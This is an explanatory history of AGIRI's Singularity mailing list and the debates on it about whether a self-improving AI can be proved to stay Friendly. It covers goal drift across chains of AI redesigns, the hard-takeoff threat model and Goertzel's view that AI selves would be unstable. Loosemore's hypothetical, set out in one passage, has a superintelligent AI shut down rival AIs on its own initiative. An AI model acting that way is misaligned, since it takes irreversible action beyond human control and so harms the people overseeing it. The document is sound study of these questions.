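# The Singularity mailing list of the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI)

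## How the Singularity list began and what it was for

The Singularity list was a public email discussion group about the technological singularity, the expected point at which AI smarter than humans changes the world faster than people can predict. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, sponsored it in the 2000s. AGIRI had a second list on how to design artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The two lists are easy to confuse because they shared a sponsor and a host, and nobody seems to have left a full account of why there were two.

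### AGIRI and Novamente

AGIRI was a small organization. Goertzel (2004), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, called it "the nonprofit side of the Novamente project" and admitted that it had not been very active. Novamente was the name of both an AGI design and the company Goertzel ran to build it. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, he chaired AGIRI while serving as Novamente's chief science officer and acting chief executive. He had earlier founded Webmind, a company of more than 120 people that also set out to build a thinking machine.

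Novamente was the successor to Webmind's AI Engine. Goertzel (2002) advertised for programmers in *New Novamente team members sought*, writing that the finished system would be a seed AI, a program that improves itself, capable of starting a hard takeoff. In a hard takeoff, such a program passes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. So Goertzel's team expected their design, if it worked, to bring on the Singularity.

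The design relied on two learning methods, BOA and PTL. BOA searched for useful small programs by modelling what earlier successes had in common, and PTL was a form of probabilistic logic. In the draft book he excerpted in December 2004, Goertzel argued that the two would probably be enough for general intelligence if integrating them more closely let BOA learn programs of 500 to 1,000 nodes. Whether it would was still an open question. Some early readers had told him that the design was too complicated, with too many parts that could go wrong. He agreed that it was complicated but replied that the brain is too.

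Money was the more pressing problem. Most of Novamente's income came from consulting work in narrow AI (software for one kind of task), and Goertzel found progress on those terms far too slow. That same month David Hart, who worked with him on AGIRI, announced a drive to raise $80,000 to build, by the end of 2005, a version of Novamente that could control a body in a simulated world and talk and interact with other characters there. AGIRI was also looking for programmers, paid or unpaid, and Goertzel and Hart recruited through email lists. Goertzel complained that society at large, computer scientists, and even AI researchers did not support the pursuit of AGI, which may be part of why the lists mattered so much to him.

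### The Singularity, SL4 and Friendly AI

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, popularised the idea of the Singularity. He began speaking about it in the 1980s and wrote his first article on it in 1993, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Centauri Dreams, a blog about spaceflight, quoted his short version from the notes to a later talk: people may fairly soon create, or become, "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". (Note the "or become". Vinge's Singularity need not come from AI alone, though AI dominates the surviving messages on AGIRI's list.)

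In the essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge guessed that developing the software for self-aware machines would take many false starts, so they would appear only once hardware was well ahead of human brains. Until then, he thought, the sceptics would get good press. The organiser of *A Critical Discussion* found enthusiasts' arguments about the Singularity so wide-ranging that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough for proper criticism, and invited 34 people in the hope of a more focused discussion.

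One place people had such arguments was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". The name refers to the highest level on a scale that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had devised to rate how startling people find ideas about the future. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first SL4 message to 6 February 2000. People there discussed superintelligent AI, transhumanism (using technology to overcome human biological limits) and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They also posted notices, including Goertzel's 2002 advertisement and an April 2003 message from Yudkowsky about his own need for "extremely bright programmers".

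He wanted them for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which he had founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. SIAI's official purpose at first was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". SIAI and Novamente therefore wanted to build much the same machine, and they were on good enough terms for Goertzel to serve as SIAI's director of research from 2007 to 2010.

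"Friendly AI", with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it grows more capable. Keeping the goals good is the hard part, because a program that can rewrite itself might rewrite its goals too. The fullest early treatment was *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length document that served as background to a shorter set of SIAI guidelines for developers. Goertzel endorsed it as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

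### The list and its archive

Subscribers to an AGIRI list emailed a single address, and a server belonging to Listbox, a commercial service, sent copies to everyone on the list, normally including the sender. Michael Wilson, research director of a company called Bitphase AI, once apologised to the Singularity list for posting the same message twice. His mail program had dropped the returning copy of the first, so he thought it had failed to send. Subscribers replied by quoting a few lines, answering them, and then quoting a few more, so a single email can hold several layers of an argument.

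A website called the Mail Archive numbered the list's messages and kept public copies that anyone could read without joining. Most of what can now be said about the Singularity list comes from that archive, but only some of the messages still open. Some of these show no date, so their numbers are the only clue to when they were sent. Each readable message ends with a short footer that names AGIRI as sponsor and explains how to unsubscribe.

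The AGI list has lasted longer than the Singularity list. It moved to a newer service, Topicbox, where the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg was answering questions around the end of October 2024.

### When it began

In an undated note on his website, Goertzel wrote that he had started both lists in 2004. He wrote the note years later, when the page for joining and leaving the lists had long been offline.

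The date is wrong for the AGI list, which was already well established by 9 May 2003. On that day Bill Hibbard, a researcher in Madison, Wisconsin, sent a critique of SIAI to two addresses, one of which was agi@v2.listbox.com. The critique, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), included a link to message 390 in the list's archive. In message 31, Goertzel defends a remark he made on 2 November 2002. If the archive and the list began together, such a low number suggests that the list started in autumn 2002. The list could be older if the archiving began late.

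There is no evidence that decisive for the Singularity list. Its earliest dated message that still opens is from 24 October 2006. Wilson's apology and a post in which Ben Goertzel speculated about the selves of future AIs are undated, but their archive numbers place both at about the same time. There are roughly two years between Goertzel's date and the earliest dated message.

Evidence from inside the gap is weak. In June 2006, Yudkowsky copied a dispute with Hibbard to SL4, two transhumanist lists and the AGI list, but not to the Singularity list (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). The Singularity list may not have existed yet, it may have been small, or he may not have thought of it. The message footers are slightly more useful. AGIRI's own appeal for money, sent to the AGI list in December 2004, ended with instructions for unsubscribing but no mention of a sponsor. By October 2006,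 a line naming the sponsor was standard on the Singularity list. AGIRI's formal sponsorship may therefore have begun after 2004, even if the lists are older.

Goertzel could well be right about the Singularity list and have mixed up his memory of it with that of the older AGI list, an easy mistake to make years later, but this is a guess. The archived messages show only that the Singularity list was running by October 2006.

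### Why there were two lists

No charter or launch announcement for the Singularity list has turned up. Its founder, Goertzel, stated its purpose only in his note, where he wrote that one list was for AGI discussion and the other for Singularity discussion. Anything more exact is an inference from the lists' names and what people wrote.

Yudkowsky had been far more explicit about an earlier list, the Singularitarian list, which he launched in March 1999. His launch notice, *LIST*, restricted membership and limited discussion to specific efforts and immediate choices. Members were supposed to be bringing about the Singularity as fast as possible. The notice ruled out "futuristic debate" and any discussion of the Singularity proper. Judging by its messages, AGIRI's Singularity list hosted the kind of discussion that Yudkowsky had banned.

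The Singularity list was for discussing the consequences of AGI rather than its design, which belonged on the AGI list. In October 2006, subscribers discussed Goertzel's question of whether supporters and opponents of the Singularity might end up in a massive violent conflict, as the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had predicted. One found the idea of technologists marching into battle absurd. Another replied by citing the Luddites, who wrecked English mills in 1811 and 1812 until the army put them down. On the AGI list in November 2002, by contrast, Goertzel explained how one might define intelligence mathematically, as the maximisation of some quantity by a system interacting with a changing environment. He held that the general problem of intelligence, defined this way, cannot be solved without infinite computing power.

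Hibbard's critique of May 2003 was almost entirely about consequences, yet it went to the AGI list. His main complaint was that SIAI had left out politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations from Congress would be "completely unworkable", and relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard thought this was naive about power. He expected the dangerous AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's desktop machine. The corporations and governments that owned those computers would choose the AIs' values, which would be profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, and a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

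He also had technical objections. He argued that SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. An AI could apply the definition of friendliness only after it had become superintelligent, which left the programmers to pick the values that guided its learning until then. Hibbard also thought that SIAI had the wrong model of intelligence, because Bayesian reasoning, which revises beliefs as evidence comes in, would not be enough without sensory experience and learning from reward. Yudkowsky (2003) replied to both lists within six hours, under the same subject line.

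Moving quarrels like this off a design list would have been a sensible reason to start a Singularity list, but nobody involved is on record as giving that reason. The split between the two lists did match a division that other people saw at the time. SIAI held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford on 13 May 2006, and AGIRI held a workshop in North Bethesda, Maryland, a week later. Afterwards, in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, the blogger LaBlogga (2006) described a singularity movement and an AGI movement, each with its own key people. LaBlogga thought both were too fond of theory and that the singularity people especially lacked a common vocabulary.

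In practice the subjects overlapped, because whether an AI's arrival goes well depends a good deal on its design. By late October 2006, Wilson was using the Singularity list to explain what a theory for verifying an AI's behaviour would have to contain.

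## An exchange on whether an AI can be proved safe

Around late October 2006, Michael Wilson and another subscriber, Matt Mahoney, argued on the Singularity list about how anyone could be confident that a self-improving AI would stay friendly. Both thought the danger was real, but they disagreed about a compromise that Wilson would accept if full mathematical proof turned out to be too hard.

The exchange survives in message 318, the one that opens with Wilson's apology for posting twice. It contains both sides because Wilson quoted Mahoney at length. The message is undated, and its archive number is the only evidence that it was sent around late October.

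### Mahoney's chain of successors

Wilson had written that hybrid approaches were almost certainly better than theories that rely on good behaviour emerging by itself, and he guessed that Goertzel had a hybrid in mind. He added that if a fully formal theory of Friendly AI proved impossibly difficult, "we might have to downgrade to some form of probabilistic verification". Mahoney replied that a hybrid was still risky. Wilson didn't dispute this. He thought that any seed AI was risky and that people could only compare levels of risk.

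Mahoney then asked readers to suppose that someone builds an AGI on a neural model, with the weaknesses of a human mind. It has a poor short-term memory, learns slowly, makes arithmetic mistakes and cannot deliberately delete what it knows. People have the same weaknesses but get round them with tools. A person with pencil and paper can solve many more problems than a person without, and a calculator helps further. Someone who can program a computer is more powerful again, and someone who controls a network of millions of computers is more powerful still. With the AGI in that person's place, Mahoney wrote, "you have all the ingredients to launch a singularity".

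The AGI would use the network to build a more powerful AGI, which would build another, and so on. Mahoney concluded that "you cannot make a mistake anywhere along the chain," so the human programmers and every AGI that programmed a successor would have to get friendliness right.

Wilson answered "Absolutely," at least to the part about tools, and thought the danger was, if anything, greater than Mahoney's comparison suggested. He argued that people use calculators through slow, unreliable physical interfaces, while an AGI would have the equivalent connected directly to its brain, and that even a brain-like AGI might run much faster than a human brain. Wilson therefore considered AGI dangerous even if one doubts that it could manage a hard takeoff on its own.

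(Part of the disagreement was about a word. Mahoney had wondered whether "hybrid" meant an AGI with conventional computing added. Wilson pointed out that any AGI on a general-purpose computer would have access to conventional computing unless its builders successfully sealed it off. By "hybrid" he meant the theory that people use to design and check the AI. The AI itself could have any structure.)

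### Three kinds of assurance

Wilson's first choice was for designers to prove that the AI's goals would stay Friendly however it rewrote itself, and then to add many layers of redundancy in case they had missed something. He didn't describe such a proof in message 318. On SL4, Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, had asked for a model of the AI that puts essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes, given the AI's starting data and code and assuming that its chips behaved as their designer said they would. This was a research goal that nobody had met. On his website, Yudkowsky listed a formal theory of how a mind would modify itself, including the part that does the modifying, as something he still meant to work out.

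A hybrid theory came next in Wilson's ranking. Designers would first prove some constraints to narrow what the AI could do, then calculate the probability that it stays Friendly within them, perhaps using experimental evidence. To take an invented example, they might prove that an AI can never change its goals without running a certain check, then estimate from trials how often the check lets a bad change through.

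Purely informal methods ranked lowest. In these, designers rely on a general understanding of the system and expect good behaviour to emerge. Wilson expected a well-understood mixture of formal and informal controls to be a big improvement on this, but a careless mixture could be worse. In a brain-like network, each part affects mainly its neighbours, which gives a little protection against sudden changes to the whole. A system based on formal constraints can override that protection because it can analyse the entire mind and transform it all at once.

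Wilson ranked probability below proof for several reasons. People make serious mistakes when they reason about probabilities, even with formal probability theory, though he thought the formal theory much better than guessing. It is also hard to extend a calculation about one AI to the different AI it turns itself into. Worst of all, any real uncertainty that compounds with each redesign would soon make the theory useless for an AI in takeoff. He hoped that narrow AI could help people develop better theories of Friendliness, and reported modest success with this.

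Safeguarded AI, a more recent research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, made a change rather like Wilson's "downgrade". *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) widened one strand of the work beyond "sound bounds", which are limits that definitely hold, to include estimates with only an asymptotic guarantee. Such estimates approach the right answer in the long run but may be wrong at any given moment. They qualified only if they involved adversarial training, in which developers train a system on cases chosen to make it fail. ARIA said it made the change to include every approach it wanted to explore, a milder reason than Wilson's fear that proof would be impossibly hard.

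### How small errors add up

Neither Wilson nor Mahoney put numbers on the argument. The figures below are invented, to show how it works.

Suppose that each redesign has a 0.99 probability of keeping the AI's goals intact, independently of the others. The probability that two in a row keep the goals is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. For 100 redesigns it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The AI has probably lost its original goals by the 69th redesign. For a 0.99 chance of keeping the goals through all 100, each redesign could have at most about a one in 10,000 chance of changing them.

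But a better AI might also be a more careful engineer. If the error rate starts at 1% and halves at every step, the error rates add up to less than 2%, however long the chain is. The chance that Mahoney's chain never fails is then about 0.98.

Slower improvement may not be enough. Suppose the error rate is 1% at the first redesign, half a percent at the second, a third of a percent at the third, and so on. These rates shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the AI eventually fails, though it may take an extremely long time.

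| Error rate at each redesign | Chance that the goals survive 100 redesigns | Chance that they survive forever |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1%, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of that, and so on | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1%, halving each time | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The argument for proof therefore holds only if errors shrink too slowly, and Wilson gave no evidence about how fast they would shrink. He may well have been right to be cautious, since nobody had a self-improving AGI to measure.

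The sums also assume that every redesign brings a new, independent risk, whereas a flaw in the original theory is a single risk shared by all the redesigns. If there is a 1% chance that the theory is wrong, and it otherwise protects every redesign, the chance of success is 0.99 for a chain of any length. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of SIAI under its later short name, objects that a proof of friendliness "may simply be wrong", because even mathematical reasoning is uncertain. That is true, and Wilson's layers of redundancy suggest he knew it. But this doubt counts only once, rather than at every step as in a step-by-step estimate, so proof keeps its advantage as long as its assumptions stay true for each new AI.

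Repair would also change the calculation. If every AI in the chain had a 50% chance of noticing and undoing an inherited error, its goals would be right about 98% of the time in the long run, even at a constant 1% error rate. Wilson allowed for repair, but only if the AI had an accurate description of what the theory of Friendliness was supposed to achieve. Without one, an AI whose goals had drifted would judge itself by those goals and might see nothing to fix. He referred Mahoney to *Creating Friendly AI* for ways to reduce the risk. Yudkowsky came to consider everything he had written up to 2002, including that document, "completely obsolete".

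Later work complicates Wilson's ranking, because some proofs are themselves probabilistic. Carlson, in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, considers much the same chain, in which one AGI quickly leads to a series of far more powerful ones, and recommends probabilistic proof methods for it. In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks a much stronger system random questions, and each round lowers the chance that a false claim is accepted. If each round halved that chance, 20 rounds would bring it below one in a million. A checker could in principle run enough rounds at every redesign to stop the errors from adding up. However, it needs an exact statement to check, and nobody has written one for "this AI is good for humanity".

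### Loosemore's motivational system

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who wrote on SL4, thought that proof was the wrong thing to ask for. *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (Wilson, 2005) quotes and answers a passage in which he wrote, "Proofs are for mathematicians." Loosemore compared the demand to asking for proof that no tree could ever naturally evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf, presumably meaning that people can be quite sure of this without being able to prove it.

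Loosemore wanted to make the AI safe through its motives. *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005) describes an AI with an intellect and, underneath it, a motivational system that determines what the intellect feels compelled to do. Brian Atkins of SIAI had objected that an AI could understand its own motives perfectly well without wanting to change them. He asked where in its software an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would decide to override that goal. Loosemore answered that under stress he sometimes shouted at his son, and that he regretted it so much that he would have switched off his anger for good if he could. He insisted that this wish came purely from self-knowledge and that no new motive lay behind it. Atkins could have replied that the motive was the care Loosemore already felt for his son.

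Loosemore then imagined a new AI that reads its own design and finds that its only motive is curiosity. It can give itself any other motive, and could even make producing paperclips its greatest joy. He thought it would divide the possible motives into two classes. "Divergent" motives, such as axe-murdering or simple amorality, might eventually lead it to wipe out all sentient life. Compassion for sentient beings was "convergent", because it would limit every later choice. He argued that an AI with no feelings either way would lean towards compassion, since it would know that its own thinking was a product of the sentient beings who came before it. It would then shut down any rival AIs until it could make them compassionate too.

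He admitted that this outcome wasn't certain and claimed only that the AI would be "slightly inclined" towards it. This is a weak safety argument because Mahoney's chain requires better than 0.99, and a slight inclination falls far short of that.

Six years later, Loosemore (2011) made a stronger argument in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*. He described thinking as the product of many simple agents, each adjusting to its neighbours until they settle into a stable pattern. The motivational system steers this pattern through a very large number of constraints that reinforce one another, so a bizarre new motive would have to break many of them at once. He argued that an AGI that began with empathy for humans would therefore keep returning to it, and that if it redesigned itself, it would choose designs that preserved that empathy. He thought a cosmic ray striking its motivation module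 was about as likely to make it violent as a similar accident was to give a person a working third arm. He conceded that humans are not safe, but blamed the selfish and aggressive modules that evolution had given them, which an AGI's designers could leave out.

This is a direct reply to the compounding argument, because errors would not build up in a system that keeps correcting itself. But Loosemore was still working on his AGI in 2011, so he was arguing from a theory of how minds work, not from a finished machine. The argument also fits badly with his claim in 2005 that an AI's final motives were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with", because understanding could override them. If understanding can switch off anger, it might also be able to switch off empathy.

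Wilson answered the 2005 proposal, not this later version. He accepted that a formally verifiable AGI would look more like software than like an organism, and saw this as an advantage because computers are designed to run software. Loosemore had proposed building many small cognitive systems with different motives and letting them interact in simple virtual worlds, where researchers could watch for signs of breakdown. Wilson granted that this was not unreasonable in outline and that Goertzel had favoured something similar, but he called it "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". He wrote that nobody could design stable Friendly motives by trial and error, and that the attempt would probably kill everyone.

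Wilson also brought up an earlier point, that a human-like AI loses any safety advantage unless it is perfectly human-like. This is a problem for the 2011 version too. A human mind without selfishness or aggression is not a copy of any existing mind, so experience of people is not much of a guide to how it would behave.

### Goertzel's case for learning by experience

Goertzel also favoured experiments, but he was less sure than Loosemore of how they would turn out. He explained this in a 2010 blog post carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). By then he was working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that Novamente and SIAI had helped to fund. SIAI's supporters had filled the comments on an earlier post with warnings that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everybody, and some of them hoped his work would fail.

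Goertzel gave the name "SIAI's Scary Idea" to their belief that advancing towards AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He found no clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together himself. In his version of the argument, a mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to humans, and because human values are complex and fragile, an AI with roughly human values might soon stop respecting them. Once AGI reached a certain level, a hard takeoff would be fairly likely, and it would probably end badly for people unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design.

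He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed throughout history, and he thought they were fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress up to that level to be somewhat gradual. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction.

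Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical computer relies on the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Researchers might show that an AI will always pursue some goal G, but they don't know how to turn an everyday idea like "safety" into a precise G. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design might be a path to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

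The plan in the IEET post was to build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would use the results to develop a proper theory. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and restrain dangerous technology. Goertzel thought that AIs would learn human values best by interacting with people, and admitted that such a process doesn't readily provide guarantees.

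His point about G is a serious problem for Wilson, because a perfect chain of proofs doesn't help if the first goal was wrong. It is also a problem for Goertzel, because researchers who can't define safety may not recognise its absence in an experiment. A young AI might also behave well only because it is weak and depends on its makers, and studying it may not reveal much about the AI it becomes after 50 redesigns.

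The answer depends largely on how fast AI improves. If progress is as gradual as Goertzel expected, people can examine each new AI before it builds the next, and errors have less chance to accumulate. In a hard takeoff, Mahoney's chain of AIs could be complete before anyone had time to examine them.

### Proof and testing today

Developers of the most capable AI models now rely on testing, because nobody has a proof that such a model is safe. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposed applying proof to an easier target. A powerful neural network would write ordinary programs with proofs that they meet their specifications, and people would deploy those programs instead of the network. This approach, which he called vericoding, succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language made for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The proofs cover the programs but not the network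 that wrote them, and Tegmark said of superintelligence that "we still don't know how to control it". David Dalrymple, a leading figure in ARIA's programme, no longer sees formal verification as the main answer. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he still considers proof tools essential, but now thinks the crucial question is whether aligned AIs can recognise shared ideas of good and band together to defend them.

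## Ben Goertzel's post on whether superhuman AI will have a self

Shortly before Wilson and Mahoney argued about whether an AI's goals would survive repeated redesign, Ben Goertzel sent the Singularity list a passage about whether an AI's self would survive it (message 230). He explained that he had been writing something that day "for a semi-academic publication" and had found himself adding a paragraph on why superhuman AIs after the Singularity were unlikely to have selves in anything like the human sense. He pasted in that paragraph and the five before it.

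### Date and publication

The message is undated, but Goertzel probably posted it in October 2006. Nearly the same passage appears in his paper *A System-Theoretic Analysis of Focused Cognition*, dated 4 November 2006. The email is evidently the earlier version, since it has "XX" where the paper gives the years of the cited works. Goertzel also changed "forward and backward inference" in the email to "forward and backward synthesis" in the paper. The message's archive number is consistent with this date.

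The paper came out in Dynamical Psychology (DynaPsych), an online journal on Goertzel's website. He had published there before and had co-edited a book of its early articles, so "semi-academic" is a fair description.

Goertzel (2007) thought that Novamente paid more attention than other AGI projects to self, free will and reflective awareness, which he expected to emerge from simpler processes working together. For a 2006 workshop, he had written a thought experiment on how they might emerge in an agent in a simulated 3D world (Goertzel, in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*). By November 2006, nobody had seen them emerge in Novamente itself.

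### What a self-model does

Goertzel used "self" to mean a self-model, the picture a mind builds of itself from patterns it notices in its own workings and in the world around it. He took the idea from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the psychologist Seymour Epstein. By this modest definition, a robot that tracks how far its arm can reach already has the beginnings of a self.

The main use of a self-model is to guide action, because anything with a body has to know what it can do. Goertzel also thought that people use their selves as a source of analogies. Sometimes this goes wrong, as when they treat trees and rocks as persons. But it can also support rigorous thought. He cited George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who trace mathematics back to metaphors, and he thought that most of those metaphors rest on the mind's idea of itself as a thing in space and time. (If so, an AI without a stable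 self might have to do mathematics on some other basis. Goertzel didn't follow this up.)

A self-model can be useful without being accurate, and Goertzel thought a more accurate one was sometimes no better. He gave no example, but a nervous speaker who overrates their talent may well give a better speech. But someone whose picture of themselves is badly wrong will keep failing at what they set out to do.

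They may also never find out why. People act on what they believe they can do, and then treat the results as evidence about themselves. Someone convinced that they can't learn to swim stays out of the water and so never discovers the mistake. Goertzel thought one way out was for the self-model to include the knowledge that trying things more or less at random often helps.

### How a self settles

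Goertzel described the self as the product of a loop with two steps. In the backward step, a mind looks at its own behaviour and asks what kind of system it must be to have behaved that way. In the forward step, it uses the answer to decide what to do next. It then repeats the process with the new behaviour.

In the paper, Goertzel treated this as one case of a general pattern in thinking. Forward synthesis combines ideas already in the mind into new ones and keeps those that look most useful for the current goal. Backward synthesis searches memory for simpler ideas that would produce the ones now in mind, which amounts to explaining them. He wrote the alternation as

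S(t+1) = B(F(S(t) + I(t)))

S(t) is part of what the system knows at time t, and I(t) is what arrives from outside. F is the forward step, and B is the backward step.

Some processes of this kind have an attractor, a state or pattern that they move towards and return to after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Goertzel hypothesized that the self is roughly an attractor of this loop. During early childhood the picture becomes stable enough to survive new experiences. After that, a person might go through hundreds of thousands or even millions of rounds before the picture changes dramatically.

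None of this can be derived from the equation, because F and B are left unspecified and new input keeps arriving. Goertzel called his argument "relatively informal" and relied largely on introspection, since experiments on the subject are extremely difficult. He conceded that the self isn't strictly a mathematical attractor, because it may change a good deal over a long period.

### A worked example

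As an invented example, suppose a child could solve eight puzzles an hour if she were fully confident, but believes she can manage only four. Her doubts slow her down, so she solves six, halfway between the two. She then raises her estimate halfway towards that result, to five. In the next round she solves 6.5 and raises her estimate to 5.75. The gap between her estimate and her ability shrinks by a quarter each round, so after ten rounds her estimate is about 7.8. After that it hardly moves, and if a bad day lowers it, it rises again.

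Now suppose an AI starts with the same figures and rules but doubles its speed between rounds. If it carries its old speed estimate over unchanged, the estimate never settles, and in the long run it is only about 40% of the AI's real speed.

But an AI that has just doubled its speed could double its estimate too. The table gives the estimate at the end of each round, next to the true ability in that round.

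| Round | Child | AI that ignores its redesign | AI that allows for its redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| 2 | 5.75 of 8 (72%) | 7.75 of 16 (48%) | 11.5 of 16 (72%) |
| 3 | 6.31 of 8 (79%) | 13.81 of 32 (43%) | 25.25 of 32 (79%) |

The AI that takes its redesign into account learns about itself exactly as quickly as the child does. Goertzel's conclusion therefore requires the AI to change in ways it can't forecast, not just change rapidly.

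Goertzel imagined an AI that, as soon as it understands itself decently, "radically modifies itself and hence violates its existing self-model". It would have designed the change itself and would know a lot about it in advance. It might still be surprised by the result, as programmers often are by their own programs. The surprise might be greater if it became a new kind of mind rather than just a faster one.

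### Possible or likely

Goertzel used the word "unlikely" in his covering note, but he was more cautious in the passage itself. There he wrote only that the stability of human selves "may not exist" in AIs that can improve themselves, and that there "may be a situation" in which no stable self forms.

The weaker claim is easy to accept. To support the stronger one, Goertzel would have to show that most superhuman AIs would keep rewriting themselves radically, faster than they could update their self-models, and he gave no argument for this.

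Whether a self counts as stable also depends on whether one measures in rounds of the loop or in clock time. An AI that ran the loop a thousand times faster than a person, but kept each self for as many rounds as a person does, would replace its self a thousand times as often. People would find it bewilderingly changeable, though measured in rounds it would be as stable as an adult human. Goertzel seems to have wavered on this point. He wrote that an AI's self might be stable over much shorter periods than a human's, and in the next sentence that no reasonably stable self would ever emerge.

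On his website, Yudkowsky outlined an argument that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep their original motivations, because a mind judges each rewrite by its present goals and would reject one that replaced them. Atkins reasoned in much the same way about the paperclip AI.

That covers only deliberate changes. Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, discussed the accidental changes that had worried Wilson and Mahoney, which he called "goal drift". He said he had found new ways to think about the problem but had not solved it. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, argued informally that an AI with a particular architecture might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence.

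Goals and self-models are different, though. An AI could keep the goal of making paperclips while replacing every belief it had about how it works, so Yudkowsky's view of goals and Goertzel's view of selves could both be right.

An AI still has reasons to keep its self-model fairly steady. A ten-year plan depends on what the AI will be able and willing to do in year nine, and nobody can rely on its promises without knowing how its next version will behave. An AI with long-term plans would benefit from redesigning itself in steps it can predict, like the AI in the last column of the table.

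*Does Robust Agency Require a Self*, an essay on machine intelligence, argues instead that an agent can cope with a disruptive or hostile environment only if it actively maintains a "self" distinct from that environment, meaning a practical boundary between what belongs to the agent and what doesn't. An AI could keep such a boundary through any number of redesigns, just as a company can keep its own bank account after replacing all its staff and products. The AI would then have a self at least something like a human one, which is more than Goertzel allowed in his note.

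### A later mathematical version

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) describes mathematically the idea of an AI outrunning its own self-model. Perrier treats a system's activities as operations on its state. In the update (U), the system changes itself. In self-representation (R), it describes itself. Discrimination (D) covers the tests it uses to tell things apart, including those it uses to recognise itself.

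[U,R] stands for UR − RU. It is zero when the two operations give the same result in either order, so that a self-description made before an update still fits afterwards. The two puzzle-solving AIs both start with an ability of eight and an estimate of four. If the AI that ignores its redesign does a round of puzzles and then doubles its speed, its estimate is five. If it doubles its speed first, its estimate is seven. The AI that allows for its redesign ends with an estimate of ten in either order.

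Perrier proved that if R is built out of D and parts that the update leaves alone, then [U,R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U,D]. In the simple case where R is D applied twice,

[U,R] = [U,D]D + D[U,D]

So when an AI rewrites the tests it uses to know itself, its self-description usually changes too. It can stay the same if the terms cancel, as they do here when UD = −DU, meaning that swapping the order of update and test only reverses the sign of the result. Perrier concludes that once a system can rewrite those tests, nothing unconditionally guarantees that it remains the same system over time. Whether it counts as the same system depends on which of its features somebody chooses to treat as fixed.

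This is good support for Goertzel's claim that an AI could lose a stable self, but it has little bearing on how likely that is, because Perrier's result applies only to systems that do rewrite their own tests. Existing designs for self-improving AI tend to hold something constant. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is beneficial, keeps a fixed background for those proofs. Perrier also argues that the part making a change must itself stay unmodified until the change is complete. An AI with a fixed part would have at least one lasting thing for its self-model to describe.

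Shanahan (2011) came to a conclusion like Goertzel's without relying on instability. He thought an artificial mind need not have the "overly metaphysical conceptions of subjectivity and selfhood" that hold human philosophers back. On this view, even an AI that never rewrote itself could lack a self in the human sense. It might have an excellent self-model without believing in any deeper self behind it.

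Goertzel's last and most confident claim in the passage was that the psychology of AIs without stable selves would "almost surely" be beyond human comprehension and empathy. He may be right about empathy, but the claim about comprehension is more doubtful, because people can often predict what someone will do from their goals alone, without sharing their sense of self. If an AI's goals stayed fixed, people might understand well what it was trying to do. By Goertzel's own account, it would also go through the same cycle of acting and explaining itself as humans do.

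### Trying out a draft on the list

Goertzel apologised that the passage was "a bit long and out of context" but thought it might interest some people on the list. He pointed readers to the last paragraph, which was about future AIs; the rest was general theory of mind.

In the finished paper, Goertzel wrote at length about AGI design. He criticised rival architectures and explained that he had first worked out forward and backward synthesis to simplify Novamente's many mechanisms. He sent none of this to the Singularity list. Its subscribers received a speculation about what superhuman minds might be like, which he posted the day he wrote it, before adding the references. They could enjoy or criticise it without having to judge whether Novamente would work.

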